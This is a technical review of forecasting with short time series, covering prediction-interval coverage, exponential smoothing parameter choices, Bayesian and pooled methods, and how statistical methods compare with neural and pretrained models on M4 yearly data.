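Forecast ranges are usually too narrow, so users can't rely on them to see when a forecast from a short series is unreliable. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987) compared theoretical ranges with the actual values for the 1,001 M1 series. The ranges contained about the right share of the data used for fitting, but far more of the later values fell outside than the theory predicted. This was true for most series, horizons and methods.

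Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that, in 2002 work by Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, ranges from ETS models that should have contained 95 per cent of the actual values contained between 71 and 87 per cent. The post lists four sources of uncertainty: the random errors, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the series will continue to behave as it did. The usual formulas include only the random errors.

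The random walk with a constant average rise is one of the few cases where a forecaster can easily add the uncertainty of a parameter. If σ² is the variance of a step, the forecast variance h periods ahead is:

known rise: σ²h

estimated rise: σ²h × (1 + h/(n − 1))

With ten observations, the correct range is 25 per cent wider than the uncorrected one five years ahead and 45 per cent wider ten years ahead. An uncorrected range with a nominal 95 per cent coverage would contain only about 88 per cent of the actual values five years ahead and 82 per cent ten years ahead. With 120 observations, the correction ten periods ahead is only 4 per cent.

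Short series also make the estimate of σ uncertain. Dividing by n minus the number of fitted parameters removes most of the bias, but R still uses the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96 for a 95 per cent range. Holt's method on ten observations leaves six degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, so the appropriate multiplier is 2.45. Using 1.96 reduces the coverage to about 90 per cent, even before allowing for error in the level, the slope or the choice of model.

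Choosing the model from the data makes the problem worse. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) simulated 10,000 series from a single ARIMA model, fitted models to the first 90 values of each and forecast the last ten. When the software was given the correct model form, its prediction intervals contained only slightly fewer of the actual values than they should have. When it selected the form from the data, coverage was noticeably worse, and the shortfall grew with the horizon. The test used ARIMA models on fairly long series with no outliers or sudden changes, so a forecaster with fifteen real observations should expect a larger shortfall.

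Ellis (2016), in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, tested ranges on real series from M1, M3 and a tourism competition, and confirmed earlier findings that coverage is closer to the stated level for higher-frequency data. ETS ranges were accurate or better for all seasonal series in the tourism data, only for monthly series in M3, and for none in M1. Ellis also tried a deliberately cautious method that takes the outermost limits of the ranges from separate models. For non-seasonal data, even these ranges were too narrow in all three competitions.

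A Bayesian approach, which averages over plausible parameter values instead of using a single estimate, doesn't remove the problem either. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) tested such models on the 3,003 series of M3, simulating thousands of possible futures for each series. About 86 per cent of the actual values fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulations, rather than the expected 90 per cent. The paper also confirms that the standard ETS and ARIMA ranges were too narrow.

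The range can also be based on the errors that the method has made. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources for these errors. In-sample errors are left over from fitting the model, so they need no extra computation. Out-of-sample errors come from a rolling origin, which is more realistic but takes about 180 to 215 times as long to compute.

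The study applied four correction methods to forecasts from ETS, ARIMA and Theta models on 14,407 monthly series. Its measure scores the whole range of predicted outcomes and favours forecasts that are both narrow and close to the actual value. On average, all the corrections improved on the standard ranges, by up to 4.6 per cent. For ETS, the largest improvement was 3.25 per cent, from adding past errors to the new forecast. Using in-sample errors gave better results in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but it provided 72 more errors for each series, which may explain part of the advantage.

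This is encouraging for monthly data, but the study doesn't report coverage, and it used only series with at least 27 years of monthly values. The out-of-sample version used the first 72 observations for fitting before it collected any errors, and no yearly series in M1 or M3 was that long. Zaborowski and colleagues expect smaller gains on quarterly and yearly data.

In a very short series, the number of past errors also strictly limits how likely a range based on them is to contain the next error. Suppose a forecaster has n genuine forecast errors from the same distribution as the next one. The widest range they support runs from the smallest to the largest, and the next error falls inside it with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). This is 82 per cent with ten errors and 87.5 per cent with fifteen. Reaching 95 per cent takes 39 errors, or nearly four decades of annual forecasts.

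## 2011–2026: Steadying the estimates from a short series

A forecaster who can't wait for more annual data can make the forecast depend less on noisy estimates of the smoothing parameters and the slope. They can fix the parameters or pull them towards safer values, use data from similar series, or average several forecasts. Each method adds an assumption, and the forecast gets worse if that assumption is wrong.

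### Fixing α in advance

Winters suggested in 1960 that a firm could use the same smoothing parameters for a large class of products. This saved computing time, and it avoids the error of estimating α from a few observations. However, the forecasts lose some accuracy when the shared value isn't exactly right for a product.

The previous section gave formulas for both of these losses. Comparing them shows that if the true value is a, fixing α at b is better than estimating it when:

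|a − b| < √(b(2 − b)/n)

| Observations | Fixing α at 0.25 is better if the true α is | Fixing α at 0.5 is better if the true α is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 to 0.46 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.13 to 0.37 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 120 | 0.19 to 0.31 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

These ranges are approximate because both formulas are rough for short series. With twenty annual observations, a reasonable guess at α is usually enough, but with 120 monthly ones the guess has to be quite accurate. A bad guess makes forecasts much worse however long the series is. If the true α is 0.8, fixing it at 0.25 raises the error variance by 69 per cent.

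In *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy*, Boyd and Tomé (2026) tested fixed values on medical data. Patients receive radiotherapy in many short sessions, and healthy organs near the tumour absorb some radiation each time. Part-way through a course, the clinic wants to forecast an organ's average dose over the whole course while there is still time to change the plan. The data were 340 series of per-session doses from 32 prostate and 23 head-and-neck courses.

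Boyd and Tomé made forecasts with 5, 10, 15 and 20 sessions left, fitting each model only to the earlier sessions. They ran simple smoothing with α fixed at 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and again with α fitted to each series. They also fitted Holt's method and the damped trend, and included a Bayesian version of the plain mean. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole range of predicted outcomes with the actual result.

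Simple smoothing with α = 0.25 had the best average score at all four horizons, both for the full data set and for the head-and-neck series and the parotid (salivary) glands taken separately. The plain mean and α = 0.5 usually came closest. Fitting α to each series did not consistently improve the results. Holt's method had the largest errors when many sessions were left, and damping reduced these errors but did not remove them.

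The size of the advantage is hard to judge, because the paper shows the scores only in charts and doesn't list the course lengths. The clinic uses the method only for courses of at least 15 sessions. The value 0.25 also benefited from hindsight, because Boyd and Tomé calculated which α gave the smallest one-step errors on the complete series, including the sessions held back for the test. The best α was 0.22 for all the data, 0.25 for head and neck and 0.27 for the parotid glands. The errors changed little near these values, so a slightly different choice might have done almost as well. The twelve comparisons also overlap, since the parotid series belong to the head-and-neck group and many series come from the same patients.

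Fixing α also fixes how quickly the forecast range widens. For the total of the next h observations, the forecast variance is:

σ²[1 + (1 + α)² + (1 + 2α)² + … + (1 + (h − 1)α)²]

The terms grow because an early error also shifts the level for every later observation. Over 20 sessions with the same σ, the range is 3.7 times as wide at α = 0.25 as for a constant level, and 12 times as wide at α = 1. In the radiotherapy data, with 20 sessions left, nominal 95 per cent ranges around the plain mean contained the actual result in only 39 per cent of cases. The figure was 74 per cent at α = 0.1, close to 95 per cent at 0.3, and at least 98 per cent at 0.4 or more. So even when the plain mean gives a good point forecast, its range can be much too narrow.

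There is no reason to copy α = 0.25 to annual data. The best α for yearly averages can be close to 1, and simple smoothing does not account for the trends that yearly series often have. A better source for a fixed α is other annual series of the same kind.

### Penalising large parameters

A less rigid option is to let the data influence α but to penalise large values, a technique called shrinkage. Pritularga, Svetunkov and Kourentzes (2023), in *Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models*, replace the usual fitting criterion, the mean squared one-step error (MSE), with:

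(1 − λ) × MSE + λ × (α² + β² + γ² + (1 − φ)²)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary fitting. As λ approaches 1, the smoothing parameters approach zero, so new observations stop changing the level, slope and seasonal terms. The software chooses λ by testing one-step forecasts from several dates near the end of the series. A second version gives each parameter its own weight in the penalty, so the slope, for example, can become almost fixed while the level still adapts. Using absolute values instead of squares in the penalty worked slightly less well overall.

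The simulations used series of 28 daily observations from seven ETS models. Compared with maximum likelihood, the weighted penalty reduced the root mean squared error by an average of 16 per cent one day ahead and 8 per cent over a week. Better values of α alone can't explain gains this large, since estimating α in simple smoothing should raise the error variance by only about 4 per cent with 28 observations. Six of the seven models also had a slope or a weekly pattern, and ordinary fitting often produced extreme starting values. Shrinkage made them much more stable, although the penalty doesn't apply to them directly.

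The second test used 86 monthly series of emergency admissions at an English hospital. With about 30 months of data, the unweighted penalty reduced the error by 8.7 per cent one month ahead and by 4.4 per cent over a year. With more than nine years of data, the reductions were 10.1 and 5.6 per cent. In the simulations, by contrast, the gains were smaller on longer series. This suggests that shrinkage does more than make up for a lack of data. It may also help when the chosen model is wrong, which is harder to avoid with real data.

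One drawback was that bias rose slightly one month ahead, although it fell over a full year. Pritularga and colleagues did not test annual data or series with sudden changes. With fifteen annual observations, the choice of λ would depend on very few test errors.

For annual data, the direction of the penalty is a bigger concern. In the ten-year example that rises from 52 to 71, simple smoothing needs a high α of 0.72 to keep up with the growth. Halving α to 0.36 would lower the forecast for year 11 from 69.2 to 65.6, further from the 71.0 that a straight line gives. The penalty also pulls φ towards 1, which removes the damping that made trend forecasts more accurate in the M1 and M3 competitions. And because the starting slope has no penalty, shrinking β to zero leaves a fixed slope that may be badly wrong. A forecaster of trending annual data might prefer to penalise the slope, or to penalise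 values of φ close to 1.

### Averaging over possible parameter values

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data. The forecaster multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to get the posterior, which is the updated distribution. The forecaster then averages the forecasts from all plausible parameter values instead of using only the best-fitting one.

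Suppose, for example, that a forecaster has the series 20, 24, 22, 27, 25 and considers four values of α equally plausible in advance. To keep the arithmetic short, the forecaster uses the best starting level for each α.

| α | Likelihood relative to α = 0 | Posterior weight | Forecast for year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 39% | 23.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 27% | 23.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 23% | 24.81 |
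| 1 | 0.27 | 11% | 25.00 |

Maximum likelihood uses only the first row and forecasts 23.60, while the weighted average is 24.10. If the forecaster had considered α = 0.5 twice as plausible as each other value, the average would be 24.23. On a long series, one value of α would usually have nearly all the weight, and the prior would hardly matter.

In practice there are too many combinations of parameters to list, so software draws thousands of them at random from the posterior. Smyl and co-authors do this in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*, using a model with a more flexible trend than Holt's method. Without seasonality, its one-step forecast is:

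ŷ = ℓ + gℓ^ρ + kb

Here b is a smoothed slope that changes over time, as in Holt's method, and k usually reduces its effect. The middle term is a second trend, and its parameters g and ρ stay the same for the whole series. With ρ = 0 it adds a fixed amount each period, and with ρ = 1 it adds a fixed percentage. Values in between give growth faster than a straight line but slower than a constant percentage. For example, with g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, it adds 5 units when the level is 100 and 10 units when the level is 400. The model also allows for occasional extreme errors and for errors that grow with the level.

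The table shows the results on the 645 yearly series of M3, forecast six years ahead. Each series had 20 to 47 values, including the six held back for testing.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Actual values inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model with two trends | 15.18% | 2.48 | 85% |
| ETS, chosen automatically | 17.00% | 2.86 | 79% |
| ARIMA, chosen automatically | 17.12% | 2.96 | 73% |
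| Average of ETS and ARIMA forecasts | 16.73% | 2.85 | not given |
| Theta | 16.75% | 2.77 | 78% |
| MAPA, which combines several frequencies | 16.91% | 2.86 | 72% |

The Bayesian model's sMAPE was 11 per cent lower than that of ETS, a large gain for yearly data. It used a trend for every series, which removed the choice between a flat and a rising forecast. But a trend alone is not enough, because ordinary ETS models with an additive trend had a worse sMAPE, 18.7 per cent, across all 645 series.

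The priors alone don't explain the gain in accuracy either. Across all 3,003 series, removing the second trend from the Bayesian model raised its sMAPE from 12.29 to 13.04 per cent, almost the same as ETS's 13.07 per cent. But its forecast ranges were still much better than those of ETS. The Bayesian approach may help more with ranges than with point forecasts, although the model's treatment of extreme and growing errors also affects the ranges.

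The Bayesian model's main drawback is that it is slow, taking an average of 368 seconds per series compared with 0.3 seconds for ETS. This is no obstacle for one annual series, but a thousand would take more than four days on a single processor. In *Fast Gibbs sampling for the local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing*, Long, Bergmeir and colleagues (2024) made the fitting about ten times faster by simplifying the model and writing a sampler for it. The new version's accuracy on M3 was at least competitive with the original's. It also uses a prior that pulls the seasonal adjustments strongly towards zero unless the data support them, which could be useful for half-yearly data where seasonality is doubtful.

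Because the method uses random draws, repeated runs give different forecasts. Over seven runs, the yearly forecasts differed by 0.4 per cent on average, but by up to 50 per cent.

### Borrowing from similar series

A company rarely has only one short series. It may sell ten flavours of a drink, each with two years of monthly sales, and the flavours probably share a seasonal pattern. Estimating a separate pattern for each flavour requires 11 seasonal starting values per flavour, or 110 in total, while estimating one shared pattern requires only 11.

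In *Cross-Learning with Short Seasonal Time Series*, Chen, Boylan and Svetunkov (2023) distinguish three things that a group of series can share. With common smoothing parameters, every series reacts to new data at the same speed. With common starting values, every series begins with, say, the same December peak, but the peaks can later diverge. With common components, the series keep the same seasonal pattern throughout.

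They tested this on 69 monthly sales series from Walmart, in 11 groups such as hobbies and foods, using an automatic procedure to choose what the series in each group should share. The table compares the results with those of ETS models fitted to each series separately. The error is the median ratio of each method's mean absolute error to that of the naive forecast, so a value below 1 is better than the naive forecast.

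| Data for fitting | Method | Relative error | Actual values inside the 95% range | Relative width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Separate | 1.000 | 88.6% | 0.92 |
| 24 months | Shared | 0.974 | 97.0% | 5.66 |
| 51 months | Separate | 0.957 | 93.7% | 1.00 |
| 51 months | Shared | 0.934 | 94.7% | 0.98 |

Sharing reduced the error by 2.6 per cent with 24 months of data and by 2.4 per cent with 51 months. This difference is tiny, although the authors had expected sharing to help more on short histories. On those histories, the shared models also gave forecast ranges six times as wide as those from separate models, which makes the shared models' ranges almost useless for deciding how much stock to hold.

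Annual data have no seasonal pattern to share, so the study's 12 non-seasonal series are more relevant. Sharing improved their relative error from 0.997 to 0.974 on the short histories but worsened it from 1.015 to 1.029 on the long ones. Twelve series are too few to settle the question. Chen and colleagues also cite a 1998 study of telephone data by Fildes and colleagues, in which Holt's method and the damped trend method forecast better with common parameters than with individually fitted ones, even though nobody had optimised the common values.

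Whether sharing α helps depends on how similar the series are. Suppose the true values of α in a group have a standard deviation of d, and each series' own estimate has a standard error of s. If the estimation errors are independent, using the group's average estimate for every series gives a smaller average squared error in α than using each series' own estimate when d is less than s. For a typical α of 0.3, s is about 0.16 with twenty observations and 0.07 with 120. A common α can therefore help even a quite mixed group of annual series, but long monthly series have to be much more alike to benefit.

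The forecaster can also compromise by giving each series' own estimate a weight of d²/(d² + s²) and the group average the rest. With d = 0.1 and s = 0.16, the series' own estimate gets 28 per cent of the weight. (Neural networks trained on many series take the idea of sharing much further.)

Half-yearly data can gain more from combining series, because the seasonal difference between the two halves takes many years to estimate. If this difference is half the standard deviation of the noise, a single series needs 32 years of data before the estimated difference is about twice its standard error. Four series with the same difference and independent noise need eight years. If the same recession or cold winter affects all four, the noise is not independent and the gain is smaller.

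Sharing can also do the most harm when it includes seasonal patterns. Ice cream sales in London and Sydney peak in opposite halves of the year, so a shared pattern would show little seasonality and be wrong for both cities. In a commentary published with the article by Chen and colleagues, Marchese reports that the most restrictive models forecast badly in simulations where the series had different parameters, mainly because of the common seasonal components. Sharing only the smoothing parameters and starting values harmed the forecasts much less. On the Walmart data, the automatic procedure selected this milder option for six of the seven seasonal groups.

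How the forecaster forms the groups also matters. In another commentary, De Kok points out that products of the same brand may have similar trends, while seasonality may depend more on product type and latitude. A company might therefore want one grouping for slopes and another for seasonal terms.

### Averaging several fitted models

Even with a single series, a forecaster doesn't have to choose between a flat and a rising forecast. Akaike weights turn the scores of several fitted models into shares of a combined forecast. If Δ is a model's AICc minus the lowest AICc among the candidates, then:

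weight = e^(−Δ/2) / (sum of e^(−Δ/2) over all the models)

Suppose two models have AICc scores that differ by 2. The better one gets a raw weight of e⁰ = 1 and the other gets e⁻¹ = 0.37. Dividing each by their total, 1.37, gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, whereas selecting only the better model would give weights of 1 and 0.

In the ten-year example, the AICc of simple smoothing was 2.1 lower than that of Holt's method. The table shows how different weights would change the forecast for year 15.

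| Approach | Weight of simple smoothing | Weight of Holt's method | Forecast for year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by AICc | 100% | 0% | 69.2 |
| AICc weights | 74% | 26% | 71.8 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% | 74.2 |
| AIC weights | 1% | 99% | 79.0 |

Averaging prevents the forecast from jumping from 69.2 to 79.1 when a small change in the data reverses the order of the scores. However, the forecast still depends heavily on the criterion, because AICc and AIC weights give forecasts more than 7 units apart. The AICc weights also reflect that criterion's heavy penalties. Even if the damped trend fitted these ten values as well as Holt's method, its AICc weight would be only about 0.01 per cent, so including it would make no practical difference.

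Kolassa applied Akaike weights to exponential smoothing in 2011. Li, Petropoulos and Kang (2021), in *Improving forecasting by subsampling seasonal time series*, cite that work as evidence that averaging models fitted to the same data is sometimes enough to improve accuracy. They add that equal weights are often hard to beat with more complex schemes, a result researchers call the forecast combination puzzle. One explanation is that estimated weights are noisy, especially on short series.

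Averaging two forecasts reduces error because their mistakes partly cancel out. If both forecasts have the same error variance and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has 10 per cent less error variance. With a correlation of 0.5, it has 25 per cent less. In the M3 results above, the equal-weight average of ETS and ARIMA had an sMAPE of 16.73 per cent on yearly series, slightly better than either method alone. Equal weights also avoid comparing AIC scores between the two model classes, which is invalid.

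Averaging gives up the chance to use only the best model. If a company knows that a market is still growing, it has no reason to give a flat forecast half the weight. A combined forecast is also harder to explain to managers, since no single model describes it.

### Combining frequencies

A forecaster with fifteen years of quarterly data can sum the quarters into 30 half-yearly totals and 15 annual totals, then fit a model at each frequency. Li and colleagues explain that the totals are smoother and make the trend easier to extend, while the quarterly data show the seasonal pattern better. Combining the forecasts from all three frequencies can therefore use both strengths.

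In 2014 Kourentzes and colleagues proposed one version, the Multi Aggregation Prediction Algorithm (MAPA), which combines the level, trend and seasonal terms estimated at different frequencies. In 2017 Athanasopoulos and colleagues arranged the forecasts in a hierarchy, so that the half-yearly forecasts add up to the annual one. Suppose a half-yearly model forecasts sales of 60 and 55, a total of 115, while an annual model forecasts 105. A simple compromise is to set the annual forecast to 110 and lower each half-yearly forecast by 2.5. More elaborate versions give more weight to the forecasts that have been more reliable.

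MAPA's gains depend on the frequency of the original data. In the M3 tests in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*, MAPA reduced the sMAPE of automatic ETS from 14.14 to 13.62 per cent on monthly series and from 9.68 to 9.31 per cent on quarterly ones. On yearly series, it reduced sMAPE only from 17.00 to 16.91 per cent, and its forecast ranges were too narrow by a larger margin than those of ETS. The small gain is unsurprising, since fifteen annual values make only seven complete two-year totals, which add little information.

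Li and colleagues propose splitting seasonal data into smaller series. With half-yearly data, the forecaster fits one model to the first halves of all years, one to the second halves and one to the complete series, then averages the forecasts. This method improved on the benchmarks in tests on the M1, M3 and M4 data, but it is particularly suited to higher frequencies. Fifteen years of half-yearly data would leave only fifteen observations in each of the smaller series.

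These tests measured forecasts at the original frequency, so they don't show how much half-yearly or quarterly data improve a forecast of the annual total. The arithmetic suggests that the improvement depends on which part of the forecast is uncertain. More frequent data provide more observations for estimating α and a more recent estimate of the level, but they hardly improve the estimate of the slope. For a random walk with a constant average rise, only the first and last values affect the slope estimate, so the quarters in between don't improve it. For a straight line plus independent noise, fitting the line to annual totals gives almost the same precision as fitting it to the quarters.

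Estimating the seasonal pattern requires several complete years of consistently measured data, but small errors in it do limited harm to an annual forecast. In an additive model, if the seasonal term makes the first-half forecast 3 units too high, it makes the second-half forecast 3 units too low, and the errors cancel in the annual total. With six years of records, a forecaster might reasonably use the 24 quarterly values to estimate the current level. But six years is very little evidence about growth, so damping the trend or taking the slope from similar products would be safer.

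Quarterly data are most useful once the year has begun. The variance formula from the radiotherapy study also applies to a year's sales because, like a course of treatment, they are a total that becomes known in stages. The table uses α = 0.5 and assumes that the forecaster has already removed the seasonal pattern.

| Quarters already known | Variance of the forecast for the annual total | Share of the variance at the start of the year |
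|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5σ² | 100% |
| 1 | 7.25σ² | 54% |
| 2 | 3.25σ² | 24% |
| 3 | σ² | 7% |

By midyear, the variance has fallen by three quarters, and the forecast range is about half as wide as in January. A model that uses only annual totals would get no new information until December.

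## 2018–2026: Tests against neural networks and pretrained models on yearly series

A neural network is a flexible formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer can set these weights using many series at once, so the series share far more than a smoothing parameter. Until the M4 competition in 2018, networks often forecast business and economic series less accurately than simple statistical methods did. Researchers have since built networks that they train in advance and then apply to a new series without any fitting.

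### The yearly series of M4

The M4 competition compared 61 methods on 100,000 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020). *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) counts 23,000 yearly series among them, with 13 to 835 observations for fitting and six more years held back. Half of the yearly series had 29 observations or fewer.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
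|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 16.34% | 3.97 |
| Simple smoothing | 16.40% | 3.98 |
| Holt's method | 16.54% | 3.58 |
| ETS, chosen by AICc | 15.36% | 3.44 |
| Damped trend | 15.16% | 3.37 |
| Average of simple, Holt and damped | 14.87% | 3.28 |
| Optimised Theta (2016) | 13.68% | 3.08 |
| Muth's model with a constant rise (2024) | 13.51% | 3.05 |
| Winner: Smyl's hybrid | 13.18% | 2.98 |

The naive and winning scores are official, and the ETS scores are those Qi and colleagues reported for models selected by AICc. The rest come from *The R codes*, a page of code that accompanies a 2024 paper by Sbrana and Silvestrini and reruns the competition's benchmarks.

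Simple smoothing did no better than the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. Castle and colleagues found that M4 series are highly persistent, with each value close to the one before, so the best α is often near 1. Neither method allows for growth. If a series rises by the same amount every year, the naive forecast has a MASE of 3.5 over six years, so missed growth could account for much of its actual MASE of 3.97.

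Using a damped trend for every series beat automatic model selection, as it had in M1 and M3, but by only 0.2 percentage points of sMAPE. Automatic selection did not come out ahead on annual data even when it used the AICc instead of the AIC.

The winner's sMAPE was 19 per cent lower than the naive forecast's. Sbrana and Silvestrini's method came within 2.5 per cent of the winner using only each series' own history. It is Muth's random walk with noise plus a constant yearly rise, and it estimates only the variance ratio and the rise. The method had an advantage over the competitors because it appeared six years after the competition, when the held-back values were public, and because its code doesn't allow a downward trend, which suits a collection of mostly growing series. Optimised Theta was published before M4, so it had no such hindsight, and it came within 4 per cent of the winner.

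Differences this small between methods may not hold for forecasts made at other dates. When Castle and colleagues made one-year forecasts from several dates, the ranking of methods could change with the date. The average errors also varied from date to date about as much in M4 as in M3, although M4 has far more yearly series than M3's 645. One possible reason is that many series cover the same booms and recessions.

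### How the winning hybrid works

Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes the winning entry. For yearly data, the method starts with simple smoothing and gives each series its own α. It has no slope term because the network supplies the trend.

The method then puts all series on the same scale. It takes a window of recent values, divides each by the level at the end of the window, and takes the logarithm of each result. In the ten-year example that rises from 52 to 71, simple smoothing ended with a level of 69.2, so the last six values, 61, 58, 66, 63, 65 and 71, become −0.13, −0.18, −0.05, −0.09, −0.06 and 0.03. A series with the same shape but a thousand times as large would give the same six numbers, so the network can learn from both.

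The network moves through these windows in order, keeping a memory of 30 numbers, and also receives the subject area of the series, such as finance. It produces one output for each of the six years ahead:

ŷₙ₊ₕ = ℓₙ × exp(output for year h)

If the first three outputs were 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, the forecasts would be 71.3, 72.7 and 74.2. If all the outputs were zero, the forecast would be a flat line, as in simple smoothing.

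Smyl fitted both parts together. After each forecast on past data, the program adjusts that series' α and the weights shared by all series to reduce the error. Because each α changes, the program recalculates the levels and scaled windows on every pass through the data. Training the yearly model took 12 passes.

The final forecast for each series is an average of roughly 100 to 180 forecasts. Smyl trained five networks at once, each on its own selection of series, and forecast each series with the four networks that had fitted it best. Smyl then averaged these forecasts over the last few training passes and over six to nine complete runs.

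### What the hybrid needs from a short series

With windows of six input values and six output values, a series of 29 observations provides 18 training examples, and one of 13 provides two. Both are far too few to train a network with thousands of weights. All the yearly series together provide about 400,000 overlapping examples, which is plenty for the shared part of the model, and only α has to be estimated separately for each series.

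Smyl chose the network's settings by hiding the last six values of each series and forecasting them. A series of 13 values would then have seven left, which is less than one complete example, so the shortest series couldn't be used for this. The settings therefore suit longer series, and the shortest ones get the same settings.

Smyl's earlier tests suggest that having a large collection of series is important. On the M3 data, his networks beat classical methods on the yearly series but not on the monthly ones. The local and global trend models, which fit each series separately, did better than the networks in every category. A company with twenty annual series has a collection closer in size to M3 than to M4, and would do better to share parameters across the series, as in the previous section, than to train a network.

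### Networks trained in advance

Someone with a single series can still use a network that others have trained. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that a time-series foundation model learns from many series and then forecasts a new one from its observed history, without estimating any parameters for the new series. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

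A recent example is TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) reports that it has 330 million weights and trained on more than a trillion data points, including Wikipedia page views, Google searches and artificial series. It divides a series into blocks of 32 values and returns nine percentiles for each future period, from the 10th to the 90th. The middle one is the point forecast.

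Thirty years of annual data fill less than one block. The model relies on patterns from its training data and does not need to estimate α or a slope from the new series, so it avoids the estimation errors that smoothing is prone to on short series. These patterns work somewhat like a Bayesian prior that the user can't inspect. If the training series mostly grew and the new one is about to level off, the forecast could be badly wrong.

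### Yearly scores and overlapping data

General rankings of these models provide little evidence about their accuracy on annual data. Many come from GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 test settings according to *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026). In one set of GIFT-Eval results, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* found three pretrained models ahead of every statistical method overall. But the benchmark's only yearly data are the M4 yearly series, as Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues note in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026).

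They give separate yearly scores for 22,974 of those series, which average 37 observations including the six test years. The table shows each method's error as a fraction of the naive forecast's, so lower is better and 1 means the two are equal. The last column gives the score for the whole range of predicted outcomes.

| Method | Was M4 in the training data? | MASE | Range score |
|---|---|---|---|
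| MOIRAI-Large | Yes | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| N-BEATS, trained for this test | Yes, without the test years | 0.794 | 0.977 |
| TimesFM (an early version) | Yes | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| Chronos-Base | Yes | 0.918 | 0.984 |
| ARIMA, chosen automatically | No, fitted to each series | 0.935 | 0.948 |
| N-BEATS, simulated data only | No | 0.944 | 0.963 |
| PatchTST, simulated data only | No | 0.989 | 0.998 |

The most accurate methods had all trained on M4. Oreshkin and colleagues trained the last two networks entirely on artificial series, so these can't have seen the test data, and neither beat ARIMA. (A further model, TTM, did worse than the naive forecast at 1.294. The paper is inconsistent about whether it had seen M4.)

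Overlap with M4 can help a model in two ways. If the model trained on the test years, it may have partly memorized those values. Training only on the earlier years teaches it what M4 series are like, which is legitimate. Smyl's hybrid did this, and N-BEATS gained a lot from it. Neither would help with a company's private sales record. The paper's list of training data gives M4 as one item, so it doesn't establish whether Chronos was trained on the yearly series.

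Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Meyer and colleagues found that only about 6 per cent of the 401 data sets used to test 22 such models had never been in any model's training data.

### Was smoothing given a fair chance?

Oreshkin and colleagues used ARIMA as their classical baseline and did not test ETS. Dividing the MASE scores in the M4 table by the naive forecast's gives 0.87 for automatic ETS, 0.85 for the damped trend and 0.77 for optimised Theta. The two sets of ratios are only roughly comparable, because the series and the way of averaging errors differ slightly. Even so, they suggest that the ARIMA baseline was weak and that a damped trend would have matched TimesFM on data TimesFM had trained on.

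The same paper contains a conflicting result. On the combined M1, M3, M4 and tourism series, about 95 per cent of which came from M4, ARIMA had the best MASE of all the methods, at 0.843 against 1.027 for MOIRAI-Large. Different ways of averaging may explain part of the reversal, but the reversal is still a reason not to rely on the yearly ranking alone.

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided overlap by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes, with 24 to 200 observations each, and forecasting 12 steps ahead. They ran automatic ETS with the default settings of StatsForecast, a Python library. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length, while the error of ETS was up to 3.50 times as large as the best method's.

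That failure occurred on monthly seasonal data with only 24 observations. Even when an ETS model had generated the series, automatic ETS never chose a seasonal model at this length, and its error was 2.7 times that of repeating last year's values. The AICc's penalty makes choosing a non-seasonal model almost inevitable. With 24 observations, the twelve extra parameters of a monthly pattern must cut the squared error of simple smoothing by 97 per cent for a seasonal model to be chosen. The problem doesn't arise with annual data.

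Another ETS failure came from the software, but it would have looked like a failure of the method in a study that used only StatsForecast. On one seasonal process with 96 observations, StatsForecast's ETS had a MASE of 2.41, while R's version had 1.04. StatsForecast's estimate of the seasonal smoothing parameter was near zero, while R's was high.

The results for simulated series without seasonality are closer to the annual case. On one process with 24 observations, an ARIMA model with the correct form and estimated parameters had a MASE of 1.351, against 1.417 for TimesFM-3. When software chose the form, ARIMA's error rose by 10 to 14 per cent on this and two similar processes. The pretrained model's advantage on short series may therefore come mostly from avoiding model selection, which a forecaster can also avoid by always using a damped trend. The simulation doesn't show whether this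 holds for smoothing, because it didn't test the use of a damped trend for every series and didn't include a random walk with noise, the case for which simple exponential smoothing is best.

### Ranges, running time and licences

The ranking can change when a test scores ranges instead of point forecasts. In the yearly results above, the N-BEATS network trained for the test beat the naive forecast by 21 per cent on point forecasts but by only 2 per cent on ranges.

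On 1,000 monthly M4 series, Ebrahim and colleagues found that nominal 80 per cent ranges contained 76 per cent of the actual values for TimesFM-3, 78 per cent for ETS and 80 per cent for TiRex, a much smaller pretrained model. TimesFM-3 had a better interval score than ETS, 4.54 against 4.98, because its ranges were narrower. Part of that gap may come from using the default ETS ranges, which Zaborowski and colleagues improved using past errors. TimesFM-3's percentiles stop at the 10th and 90th, so it can't produce a 95 per cent range directly, and a company that sets safety stock at that level would need another method for the extremes.

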